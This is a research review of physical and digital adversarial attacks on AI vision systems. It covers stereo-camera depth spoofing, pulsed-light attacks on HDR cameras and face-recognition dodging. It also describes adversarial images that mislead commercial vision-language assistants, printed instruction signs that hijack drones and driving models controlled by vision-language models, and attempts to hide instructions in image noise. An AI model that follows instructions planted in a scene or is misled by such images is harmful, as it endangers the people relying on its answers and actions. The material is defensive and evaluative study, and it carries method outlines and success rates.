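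where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the lenses and s the shift in pixels. For example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels. A regular pattern makes the search ambiguous, because one stripe looks like the next. If the software matches a stripe to a neighbour four pixels away, it gets a shift of 8 or 16 pixels and places the object at 15 metres or at 7.5.

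Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can control this error precisely with simple repeating patterns. They tested two popular commercial stereo cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. The weakness also affected two standard matching algorithms, three deep learning models and a system that combines stereo images with lidar. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, the attack needs no surrogate model or gradients, and replacing the network with a better one wouldn't necessarily help.

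The researchers also tested a full system. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system behind it judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. In a real driving setting, half a second of the pattern was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. The researchers used a real vehicle and sensors at the university's controlled test site, but the demonstration at speeds of up to 40 km/h took place only in CARLA, a driving simulator. The cameras were commercial products, but the evidence doesn't show that any car on sale would brake in response to the pattern.

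The same error can occur without an attacker, for instance at a fence with regular bars, so Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, describes it as a safety problem. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to fix it even if no one ever projects a pattern onto a car. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and developed one that uses the similarity scores from the matching step to detect and suppress false distances.

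Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *DepthVanish* that repeated textures which mislead stereo software in digital images perform poorly as physical patches, and they optimised the intervals in the pattern instead. The success of projected stripes on the ZED2 therefore doesn't show that every printed pattern would work or that every camera is vulnerable.

A stereo camera can misjudge distance even when only one of its lenses is scratched. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers placed a scratched glass cover over one lens of a RealSense camera and a clean cover over the other, and the combined distance estimate was still wrong. Image enhancement reduced the error in daylight but left roughly 30% to 45% of it. Training the models on scratched images did not stop an attack adapted to the retrained model. An attacker has to touch the camera, which is easier with a delivery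 robot on a pavement than with a device indoors.

### Pulsed light and cameras that merge exposures

Many cameras take several exposures of a scene in quick succession and merge them into one picture, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones in dark areas. The merging software assumes that the light stays the same throughout. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke that assumption with a pulsed lamp, whose flashes add more light to some exposures than to others. This corrupts the picture before it reaches any recognition model, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the camera's software.

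They tested eight physical cameras, seven of them in a dim room with the lamp two metres away. For comparison, they repeated each recording with a steady light of matched brightness and with random flashing. The effects were strongest on two consumer products. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, and about a quarter were that much darker than under random flashing. On a Wyze Battery Cam Pro, a home security camera, about a third of the frames were at least 80% darker in both comparisons.

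These percentages make the effect sound larger than it looks in the pictures, because they measure darkness against a scene lit by a lamp. On the Wyze camera, the typical brightness was 11.2 in the dim room without a lamp, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under the pulsed lamp. The attack kept an already dark picture dark despite the light shining at the camera, but it did not black out a well-lit room. The Wyze also switched on its own spotlight or infrared light in all ten trials with the pulsed lamp and in none of the twenty control trials. This is a system-level effect, but it may help the camera see.

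Among the other cameras, a Kodak and one of the Raspberry Pi modules mostly produced brighter pictures under flashing light than under steady light, and an onn indoor camera lost about half the contrast between the target and its background. As a check, Domeke and colleagues ran one Raspberry Pi camera without HDR. Between 27% and 30% of its frames were also at least 50% darker, but few were at least 80% darker. Flashing light can evidently disturb a camera without HDR, so only part of the effect they measured is specific to HDR.

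The attack also weakens quickly with distance and ambient light. On the iPhone, the effect at eight metres was about a fifth of that at two metres, and it nearly disappeared when the room was lit to 239 lux, roughly ordinary indoor lighting. Domeke and colleagues tested longer distances only in simulation, where the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and the picture changed by less than 8% in daytime.

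The eighth camera was a comma 3X running the OpenPilot software, a driver-assistance device that owners add to their cars. The car stayed parked, with the lamp three metres straight ahead of the camera, a position chosen to favour the attack. In 23% of frames, the part of the picture with a traffic cone became at least 50% darker. A speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot's screen normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when it was blocked, but under the pulsed lamp it showed neither.

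That missing path is the closest the study comes to a failure of the driving system. Domeke and colleagues did not observe what the software detected or planned, and because the car was parked, they couldn't tell whether it would have braked or steered wrongly while moving. Radar or lidar might have made up for the damaged picture if the vehicle had them. Their proposed defence, which discards the exposure that doesn't fit the others, cut the typical brightness error from about 60% to 13%, but only in a simulated camera with three exposures, one of them corrupted.

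### Face recognition

Face recognition is the best-tested product outside cars, though recent tests are small. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) attacked a commercial face-recognition camera with a pattern shown on a smartphone held near the mouth. They prepared the patterns on three open face models, without access to the camera's own model. Five volunteers each tried five personalised patterns, five times per pattern. The camera failed to identify an authorised person in 56% of attempts, compared with 24% to 28% for three older attacks shown on the same kind of screen. It still recognised people when the phone showed a plain black or white screen or a random pattern, so the failures weren't due to the phone covering too much of the face.

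This was a dodging attack, in which a person avoids being recognised as themselves. It is of little use at an office door, where the attacker would only be refused entry. It would matter more for a camera that looks for people on a watchlist, but police or border guards would probably notice someone holding a lit phone to their chin. The test didn't cover impersonation, in which the attacker is recognised as somebody else, which is the greater danger for a door or a bank account. Leonenkova and colleagues also tried the patterns on Face++, a commercial online service, but reported only its similarity scores between the altered face and the original. Their best pattern lowered the score to 0.755, compared with 0.784 for the best older attack. We can't tell whether either attack would have changed a decision without knowing the score below which a customer's system rejects a match.

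Earlier work had gone further in attacking commercial products. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of methods for avoiding face recognition, describes physical tests in which three-dimensional altered faces got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access control systems. Anti-spoofing software checks that a live person, not a photograph or mask, is in front of the camera. According to the survey, flat accessories such as printed glasses are less effective against commercial systems, partly because this software can detect them. The survey also describes transferring an attack to an unknown commercial system without any test queries as a central difficulty.

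*Ghost Attack* (2026) suggests that anti-spoofing checks don't stop every attack. It uses a nineteenth-century stage illusion to place a reflected image between the face and the camera, which deceives the recognition model and the anti-spoofing check at the same time. The physical version worked on five open-source face models. Given how road sign attacks fared when they moved from open models to cars, it would need separate tests on phones and passport gates.

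### Surveillance cameras and medical scans

Research on hiding people from surveillance cameras is further from products. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore printed patches in front of a camera. The patches worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and when the wearer faced the lens, but most surveillance cameras watch people from farther away and from above. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) assumes the attacker has complete knowledge of the detector used to design the patch, and displays the patch on a flat screen to make the trials repeatable. Both studies tested detection models, and neither shows that a particular camera on sale would miss an intruder.

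The Wyze and onn cameras in the pulsed-light study are real security products, but Domeke and colleagues measured their picture quality and did not check whether the cameras still sent an alert when a person walked past. Testing this would be cheap because the cameras cost far less than a car, and a researcher could run hundreds of trials indoors under constant light.

None of these experiments involved medical imaging, and their results don't automatically apply to it. A scanner works in a controlled room, where attacks with stickers and lamps have no obvious equivalent. An attacker would usually have to change the image file after the scan, which requires access to the hospital's systems. Someone with that access may be able to change the written diagnosis directly.

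## Do they work on vision-language models in public use?

Yes, they work if the attacker wants an assistant to mistake one picture for another. In tests from 2026, slightly altered images misled the vision-language models behind several of the best-known AI assistants, often in more than half of attempts. An uploaded picture isn't affected by the distance, glare and motion that weakened many attacks on cars. Attempts to hide a particular phrase in the pixels have been much less successful.

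### How an assistant reads a picture

A language model processes text as short pieces called tokens, each represented by a vector, or list of numbers. To enable it to process pictures too, developers convert them into vectors of the same kind. A separate network, the vision encoder, divides the picture into small squares and computes a vector for each one. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, contains 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Many encoders also compute one vector that summarises the whole picture. A smaller component, the projector, converts the encoder's vectors into the form the language model uses for text tokens. In PaliGemma 2, which NVIDIA's researchers attacked with the traffic light, the language model receives these converted vectors, called image tokens, together with the tokens of the user's question. The language model never receives the pixels, so an error in the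 encoder can affect everything it writes about the picture.

Many vision-language models use an encoder from the CLIP family or something similar. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption would get similar vectors, and anyone can download it. An attacker can therefore change a photograph until its CLIP vector resembles the vector of a different picture, or even of a phrase. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, searched for the image x that achieves

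max Σ cos( f(x), f(t) ), with every pixel value of x within 8/255 of the original.

Here t is the target, the picture or phrase that the attacker wants the model to perceive. The sum runs over several public encoders f, which serve as surrogates. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. The search, which involves no language model, runs ordinary projected gradient descent for 15,000 steps with random transformations of the image.

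Outsiders don't know which encoders the closed assistants use, so the attack has to transfer. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests why it does. They started from a random image and changed it to match a phrase describing a celebrity smoking. The resulting image contained a recognisable figure and legible fragments of the phrase. When Grok 4.2 used this image as the basis for a new one, it produced a realistic picture of the celebrity smoking. The noise is thus partly a faint drawing of the target, so any encoder that has learned to recognise the target may respond to it.

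### Honest answers about the wrong picture

Zhang and colleagues consider attacks in which the assistant follows its rules and answers honestly, but its answer is about something other than what the user sees. They call this AI authority laundering, because a falsehood gains credibility when a trusted assistant repeats it. An attack succeeds only if the answer serves the attacker and the conversation looks normal to the user. The attacker controls the picture and sometimes the question, and has full access to public encoders but only black-box access to the assistant. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent these attacks, because the model has no reason to refuse.

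To find the limits of such an attack, the researchers imagined an attacker who can make the model perceive any picture. Even this attacker couldn't get an assistant with access to current news to name a living person when asked who died today. But an attacker who also writes the question can show users a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, make the model perceive a portrait of a particular one, and ask "who is it?" The model correctly names the person in the portrait, and readers think that person has died.

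The study, published in May 2026, tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick, with a related Gemini model in some experiments. The researchers used a technique from 2016 to show how little skill an attacker needs. In one experiment, they altered eight genuine photographs of historical events, including the moon landing, to match the phrase "fake news", then asked each model five times whether each photograph was authentic. In another, they altered portraits of ten public figures to resemble each of the other nine and asked the models who was shown in the 90 resulting images.

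| Model | Called genuine photographs fake | Named the chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | excluded | excluded |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | excluded | excluded |

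The results for historical photographs are hard to interpret because the image files really had been altered. ChatGPT's answer about the moon landing was that the picture appeared altered or synthetic. In a separate test, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT could all use visible noise to identify which of two images had been manipulated. Some of the "fake" answers may therefore be correct about the file, although users would take them as statements about the event. Testing noise of the same strength aimed at a neutral target would show whether the answers resulted from the attack's intended target or from the presence of noise. The published table doesn't include that comparison or the rate of "fake" answers for the untouched photographs.

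The identity results don't have this problem, because detecting noise wouldn't lead a model to one particular wrong name. Hiding a person's identity worked far more often than making the model identify them as someone the attacker chose. The researchers left GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of these tests because both decline to identify people in pictures, but they didn't do so consistently. Given an altered screenshot of a newspaper report on an actor's death, both named the attacker's chosen person in every attempt, even though the article included the actor's name.

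Some errors could injure people. The researchers altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, so that models would mistake it for a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models described the product as safe during pregnancy in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the medicine and gave a warning. The attack needed a much larger perturbation budget, 32/255, because the packaging carries text.

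### The watch that looked like a Rolex

Shopping is perhaps the most plausible use, since a dishonest seller already controls the product's picture and has a reason to alter it. Zhang and colleagues showed the models a $50 watch beside a $440 Casio G-Shock and asked which to buy. All of them recommended the G-Shock at first, but they all switched to the $50 watch after the researchers altered its picture to match a $10,000 Rolex.

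An attacker can also harm a competitor this way. With unaltered pictures, every model chose an Apple Watch over a cheaper Samsung, but most chose the Samsung when the Apple Watch's picture was altered to match a toy watch made of candy. A budget of 4/255 was enough for this, though it almost never produced the chosen name in the portrait experiment. Reversing a choice between two products probably needs less change because the model's preference only has to shift slightly.

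The researchers then tested ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in assistant, on a screenshot of Amazon results for "smart watch" in which they had replaced one product's picture with a picture of a candy watch altered to match an Apple Watch. The assistant recommended that product as "more premium" than its competitors. This is close to a system-level test, but the researchers didn't put a listing on Amazon, and nobody bought anything. They also gave no success rate over many products, so the shopping examples show the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

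Looking a picture up online may not correct the error. Google's reverse image search returned results about the wrong person for one altered portrait. Zhang and colleagues also found that altered images can weaken content filters that rely on a model to interpret the picture.

### Where the attack fails

Visible text is the main obstacle, because current models read it well. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. It worked when they altered the whole screenshot, but even then, when asked what the article said, the model read the headline and identified the right person. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) presents a newer attack of the same type and also states that its method isn't designed for screenshots full of text.

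Even at 4/255 or 8/255, the noise can form patterns that an attentive person may notice, especially in a large picture. Some attacks can still work when this happens, because a seller doesn't need to fool every customer and a false claim can spread before anyone examines the picture.

Long answers can also reveal the attack. Grok recommended a pair of worn-out shoes whose picture had been altered to match Nike Air Jordans, but its answer mentioned Air Jordans, and the user could see that the shoes were something else. In another test, the model warned that a common painkiller was dangerous in pregnancy, then explained the risks of Roaccutane, an acne drug. Asking for a one-sentence answer removed the explanation and kept the false warning. An attacker can add that request only when writing the question, so a shopper who asks for detailed reasons is more likely to notice the substitution.

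Zhang and colleagues regard their success rates as lower bounds, because a real attacker could try several versions of a picture in private and publish the one that works. That is reasonable if the attacker can choose the picture freely. But Zhang and colleagues selected suitable pictures and targets by hand, so the rates don't apply to an arbitrary photograph.

### Have newer models improved?

Researchers have since tested several newer models, and the attacks still work. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, altered 1,000 photographs to resemble 1,000 others and asked each model to describe them in at most 25 words. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o gave a similarity score of at least 0.5 to the descriptions of the altered photograph and the one it was meant to resemble. The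 budget was 16/255, twice that of Zhang and colleagues, so the noise was easier to see. Jia, Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026.

| Model | MPCAttack (earlier method) | New method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 25.0–31.5% | 55.7–61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
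| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The earlier method worked less well on GPT-5.6 than on GPT-5.5, so OpenAI's newer models seem somewhat harder to fool, but the improved attack more than offset that drop. There is little sign of progress for Claude and none for Gemini. Jia and colleagues matched the vectors of groups of squares as well as that of the whole picture, and varied the brightness and colour during the search. In a smaller test on six commercial models, leaving out the brightness and colour changes reduced the average success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%.

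The August results are also the fairer test of the new method, because Jia and colleagues chose some of its settings by checking which worked best on six earlier commercial models, including those in the table. Its average success rate over all the pictures was 75.0% on those six models and 66.7% on the five August models, which were not used to choose settings. Compression, which many websites apply to uploads, offers little protection. In the smaller test, saving the altered pictures as moderately compressed JPEG files reduced the success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%.

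The attacks also work through the interfaces ordinary users see. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from October in which the normal browser versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribed altered pictures. In one example, three assistants misidentified a panda as a dog. These are individual examples, so they don't give a success rate.

Two years earlier, such attacks were less reliable. *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (2024) reported success rates for an existing transfer method of 12% on Google's Gemini, 25% on Microsoft's Copilot, 35% on GPT-4V and 50% on Baidu's ERNIE Bot. The tests used different pictures and rules, so these rates can be only roughly compared with the later ones. Newer models have also come out since the August 2026 results. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), a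 November paper on attacking vision-language models, lists GPT-6.1 Sol among its references.

### Signs that people can read

An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can write an instruction where the camera will film it. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* on drones and vehicles controlled by a vision-language model, either GPT-4o or the open model InternVL2.5 8B. They had another language model propose short commands, then searched for the best combination of words and colours by observing the target model's answers. They needed no access to the model's internals, but they assumed that the attacker knows the instructions its developers had given it.

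They then tried the finished signs on images that they had not used in the search:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses the unsafe roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone takes another car for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving model gives the attacker's command | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

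InternVL2.5 often made the attacker's preferred choice even without a sign, so its results with a sign need to be compared with that baseline. In the driving task, the sign added only about 18 percentage points. For GPT-4o, nearly all of the effect came from the sign.

Wording mattered more than appearance, but both contributed. In the landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, and optimised colours raised this to 72.8%. Optimised colours with poorly chosen words succeeded only 6.3% of the time. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which would make them less obvious to some passers-by.

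The Decoder reported the study under the headline *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, which goes further than the experiments. The driving tests used recorded street scenes and DriveLM, a research system, rather than a moving passenger car. The drone evidence is system-level but comes only from simulation. A sign reading "Safe to land" diverted the drone to the dangerous roof in 92% of flights, while without the sign it always landed on the safe one. Burbano and colleagues also put printed signs in front of a small robot car whose path was blocked. Given images from the car's camera, GPT-4o output the command to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 4.3% without a sign. One of its answers included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then gave the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as a reason to think it was safe.

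### Noise that should carry a phrase

Such an instruction would be more dangerous if an attacker could hide it in noise that people overlook. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tested whether faint noise can make a model write a phrase of the attacker's choice, such as "visit www.example.com". They used seven phrases, seven pictures and four small open models, and let the noise change each pixel's colour values by at most 16 out of 255. For each phrase, they first created an image that pushes the models towards writing it whatever the user asks. They then used AnyAttack, an existing network that converts an image into faint noise, to add the effect to an ordinary photograph or screenshot.

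The researchers compared 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one answer to a clean picture and one to its altered version. The answers differed noticeably in 66.4% of pairs, and a language model used as a judge rated the change substantial in 46.6%. The chosen phrase appeared word for word in two pairs, or 0.03%. Including close variants, such as "account number" for "card number", raises the count to 19 pairs, and including any trace of the topic raises it to 50, or 0.76%. The paper's ethics section gives the rate for the literal phrase as about 0.2%, well above the 0.03% counted.

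The 66.4% is an average of two extremes. Three of the models gave different answers in at least 98% of pairs, while the fourth, BLIP-2, never did, even though the attackers had used it to prepare the images. BLIP-2 compresses each picture into just 32 vectors before passing it to its language model, and this compression may discard the noise. Liu and Lao also offer other explanations, but they didn't run the experiment that would distinguish between them.

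Their method may also understate what a better attack could do. When Jia and colleagues tested AnyAttack on its own, it made commercial models describe the target picture in only 0.6% of cases, far less often than the newer methods. The conversion to noise may therefore have lost much of the phrase. Liu and Lao tried one of their two successful images on GPT-4o, which detected the distortion, read the original text correctly and did not produce the web address. This was a single attempt, so it is weak evidence about commercial assistants in general.

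### Why a wrong picture transfers better than a hidden phrase

Other researchers have had the same difficulty with planted instructions. Two groups reported in 2024 that image jailbreaks, pictures altered to make a model ignore its safety rules, didn't work on vision-language models other than the ones they were made for. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) attribute this to how each model represents pictures internally.

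Their simplest example has two networks that give identical answers to every input. The first computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector for the input x and w is a list of weights. The second uses the same internal vectors rotated in some arbitrary way, with weights adjusted to cancel the rotation. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. But if an attacker finds a change δ to the first network's internal vector and applies it to the second, the answer shifts by w · Qδ instead of w · δ, where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the average size of the second shift relative to the first is about

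√( 2 / (πH) ).

With 4,096 dimensions that is 1.2%, and the shift is as likely to go in the wrong direction as in the right one.

In a vision-language model, the projector plays a similar role to the rotation. Gupta and colleagues compared open models and found that no two represented the same pictures similarly after the projector. When they bypassed the projector and optimised an attack directly on its output vectors, the attack did transfer. They tested only models that join a separate encoder to a language model, so other designs may behave differently.

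The results on commercial assistants contradict this explanation if it is taken literally, because it predicts that image attacks rarely transfer. The findings are consistent if the two kinds of attack depend on different parts of the model. An attacker who wants a model to write a chosen sentence needs particular vectors after the projector, and those differ from model to model. Making the model mistake a cheap watch for a Rolex only requires the encoder to produce something like its usual vectors for a Rolex. The company has already trained its projector to translate those vectors correctly for its own language model, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the projector works.

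A printed sign avoids the difficulty in another way, because its words are part of the scene and any model that can read text will process them. However, Burbano and colleagues tuned each sign to the model they attacked and didn't test whether it worked on other models.

The gap between the two kinds of attack is probably smaller than it looks from the success rates of 66.7% and 0.03%, because the tests had different criteria for success. Jia and colleagues accepted any description similar enough to the target's, while an attack counted toward the 0.03% only if the model gave an exact phrase in answer to an unrelated question.

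## Have real attackers used these weaknesses?

Criminals have been fooling commercial vision systems for profit since at least 2018, mostly by crude means such as blurring a logo, distorting a picture or feeding a fake face into a phone. The best-documented cases show no sign that anyone computed an adversarial perturbation. But the records are poor, and an attacker who used methods from research papers might leave little trace.

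### What the incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harms and near-harms involving AI, and anyone can submit one. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched it in August 2022, it held more than 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion" returned 2 results and "adversarial machine learning" returned 6, so at most 0.5% of the reports matched either term.

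The AI Incident Database has grown a great deal since then. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, and by mid-November the database had reached incident number 1828. The March figures average about four reports per incident, so the eight results from 2022 may describe only a few separate events.

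A keyword search is a weak test, though. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly every entry has a title, a description and a date, but that the fields for the attacker's intent and the type of failure are optional and often empty. If a journalist wrote that a thief "tricked" a camera, a search for "evasion" would miss the story.

Reading the incident titles gives much the same result. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026. None of the first 122 titles describes an image altered to fool a recognition system. The largest of Atherton's ten groups, with 27 incidents, is scams and impersonation, where the victim is usually a person. At least two entries describe an attack on a model's input, but those two used text. Someone hid an instruction in a Brazilian court petition to manipulate an AI system called Galileu, and someone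 else used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies incidents in the same database by type of risk, puts 329 of 426 incidents with malicious actors under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

These proportions partly reflect where the editors looked. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo, searched the local press and worked backwards. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, which surely does not account for a tenth of the world's AI harm. An equally determined search for altered images might find cases that no one has submitted.

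Researchers who looked specifically for attacks on AI didn't find many either. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and still had only 32 security incidents, covering all kinds of AI. Many resulted from neglecting ordinary security practices. The published accounts left out so much about the company and the application that the attackers' motives were often unclear.

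Companies may keep quiet about attacks to avoid embarrassment. An anonymous survey can partly get around this. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues questioned 139 people who work with machine learning. Twenty-four said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems, but only three described evasion, an attack through the input to a finished model. One described job seekers gaming a recruitment system. The other two described image recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but doubted that anyone had caused these errors on purpose. The survey is weak evidence about computer vision because only about eight of the 139 worked for organisations in that field, and it can't count attacks that nobody noticed.

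### A hundred phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues then looked for attacks in the logs of a product. A security company gave them access to its detector for phishing pages, which imitate a familiar website to steal passwords. The detector takes a screenshot of a page and passes it to several image classifiers. One identifies logos, for example, and another looks for password forms. The system uses their combined score to block or allow the page, and a human analyst decides when the score is uncertain.

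The researchers restricted their search to the 40 websites that phishing campaigns imitated most often in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers independently reviewed screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and met regularly to settle disagreements. They stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 screenshots. The pages they rejected had produced uncertain results for innocent reasons, such as a new logo or a background that changes often, as Netflix's does.

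They then examined the 100 candidates in detail and counted the tactics:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so many pages combined two or more tactics. Most of the common tactics stop software from reading the company's name in its logo. Phishers have been doing this for decades, and none of the tactics requires knowledge of the model.

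If the phishers made these changes to confuse a detector, the pages are adversarial examples in the broad sense. But a blurred or cropped logo can also result from careless copying, so the table is better evidence of what confused the detector than of what the attackers intended.

Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers probably hadn't used gradients, but wrote that the only way to be certain would be to ask them. An image file doesn't record how its maker chose the pixel values. A patterned background behind a logo could come from an optimisation program, a few rounds of trial and error, or a designer who liked the pattern.

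Even if the researchers could have recognised every optimised page, 100 candidates would be a small sample. If 3% of evasive pages were optimised, the chance of finding none among 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The sample could therefore rule out a share much above 3%, but not a smaller one.

The choice of screenshots matters more, because all of them came from cases the detector was uncertain about. A well-optimised attack makes a model confidently wrong, as in NVIDIA's traffic light experiment. A phishing page that did this would have received a confident "safe" score, and no analyst would have seen it. The study is therefore good evidence about attacks that partly worked, but much weaker evidence about attacks that worked completely. The company might have learned of some of those later, from customers whose passwords had been stolen.

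Some catalogues leave out these doubts. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI run by the US non-profit MITRE, lists the phishing study as an incident in which "adversarial examples were identified" in the detector's logs. ATLAS also mixes crimes with exercises by hired or in-house testers. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* discusses another ATLAS case, in which a data leak at the face-search company Clearview AI could have helped someone prepare an evasion attack, though that does not mean anyone did. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study that found 89 real-world attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. Because ATLAS includes tests and potential attacks as well as crimes, the number of attacks by criminals is probably lower.

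### Advertisements made to pass a filter

The clearest case of criminals altering pictures to beat a classifier comes from illegal advertising. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected 4,042,690 images from social media and found that more than 4,000 of them, about one in a thousand, were pornographic advertisements altered to get past detectors of explicit content.

The advertisers added noise, changed the colours, laid transparent boxes over the picture or gave it an unusual shape. They had to leave enough of the body visible to attract customers and keep the contact details or link readable. Yuan and colleagues contrast these pictures with laboratory adversarial examples, whose noise is small and nearly invisible. Advertisers don't need to hide their changes, because interested customers won't mind a grainy picture with a coloured box on it.

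These distortions do exploit the learned model, because a person can recognize the content despite them and the classifier can't. Computed perturbations exploit the same difference in perception. The advertisers presumably found the distortions by trial and error.

In one of the cases, the advertiser disguised the link as well as the picture. The link went first to a URL shortener run by the Chinese company Sina, then through a redirector at Sohu, another large Chinese internet company, and then to the advertiser's site. A platform that checked where the link led would have seen a respectable address.

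Large platforms check much more than the image itself, which affects which attack methods are practical. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe four layers of defence against spam on Facebook. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. The fourth includes the kind of image classifiers that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer normally can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same upload may get different responses at different times. This makes it hard to improve an image through repeated queries, and the first layer is also meant to stop rapid repetition. A transfer attack avoids these obstacles because it needs no queries.

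Compression can also weaken a faint perturbation (Panebianco, 2025, *How stealthy is stealthy?*), while a coloured box survives it easily. But compression did little to stop the attacks by Jia and colleagues, so it can't explain why attackers would avoid computed noise today.

The practice seems to have continued. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) describes people who overlay a forbidden image with a harmless one or with a pattern to get it past a platform's filter. Its test images only simulate these tricks, so they can't show how common the tricks are.

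Sellers can also avoid a ban without making the model misread anything. *EVADE* (2025) uses 13,961 images from Chinese online shopping to test models on product claims that follow the letter of a platform's rules but hint at something prohibited. A model may read every word in such an image correctly and still miss the hint, so better protection against pixel changes wouldn't help.

### Fake faces, number plates and decoys

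Fraud against face checks has involved higher stakes than spam, but the known methods have little to do with perturbations. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes how, in 2018, two fraudsters deceived the face recognition in China's tax system. They animated high-definition photographs of other people with a deepfake app, then used a modified phone to send the result to the recognition software in place of the camera's picture. The software checked both identity and whether a live person was present, and it accepted the fakes.

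The attackers fed the system false video of a face that looked like the victim's, and the model recognised it. Even a model that resisted every perturbation of 8/255 would have accepted the same video. Checking that the video comes from the phone's camera would be more useful than that resistance. In a later case, in April 2026, a group in Ahmedabad reportedly used deepfakes to change the mobile number linked to a businessman's Aadhaar, India's national identity record (AI Incident Database, incident 1472).

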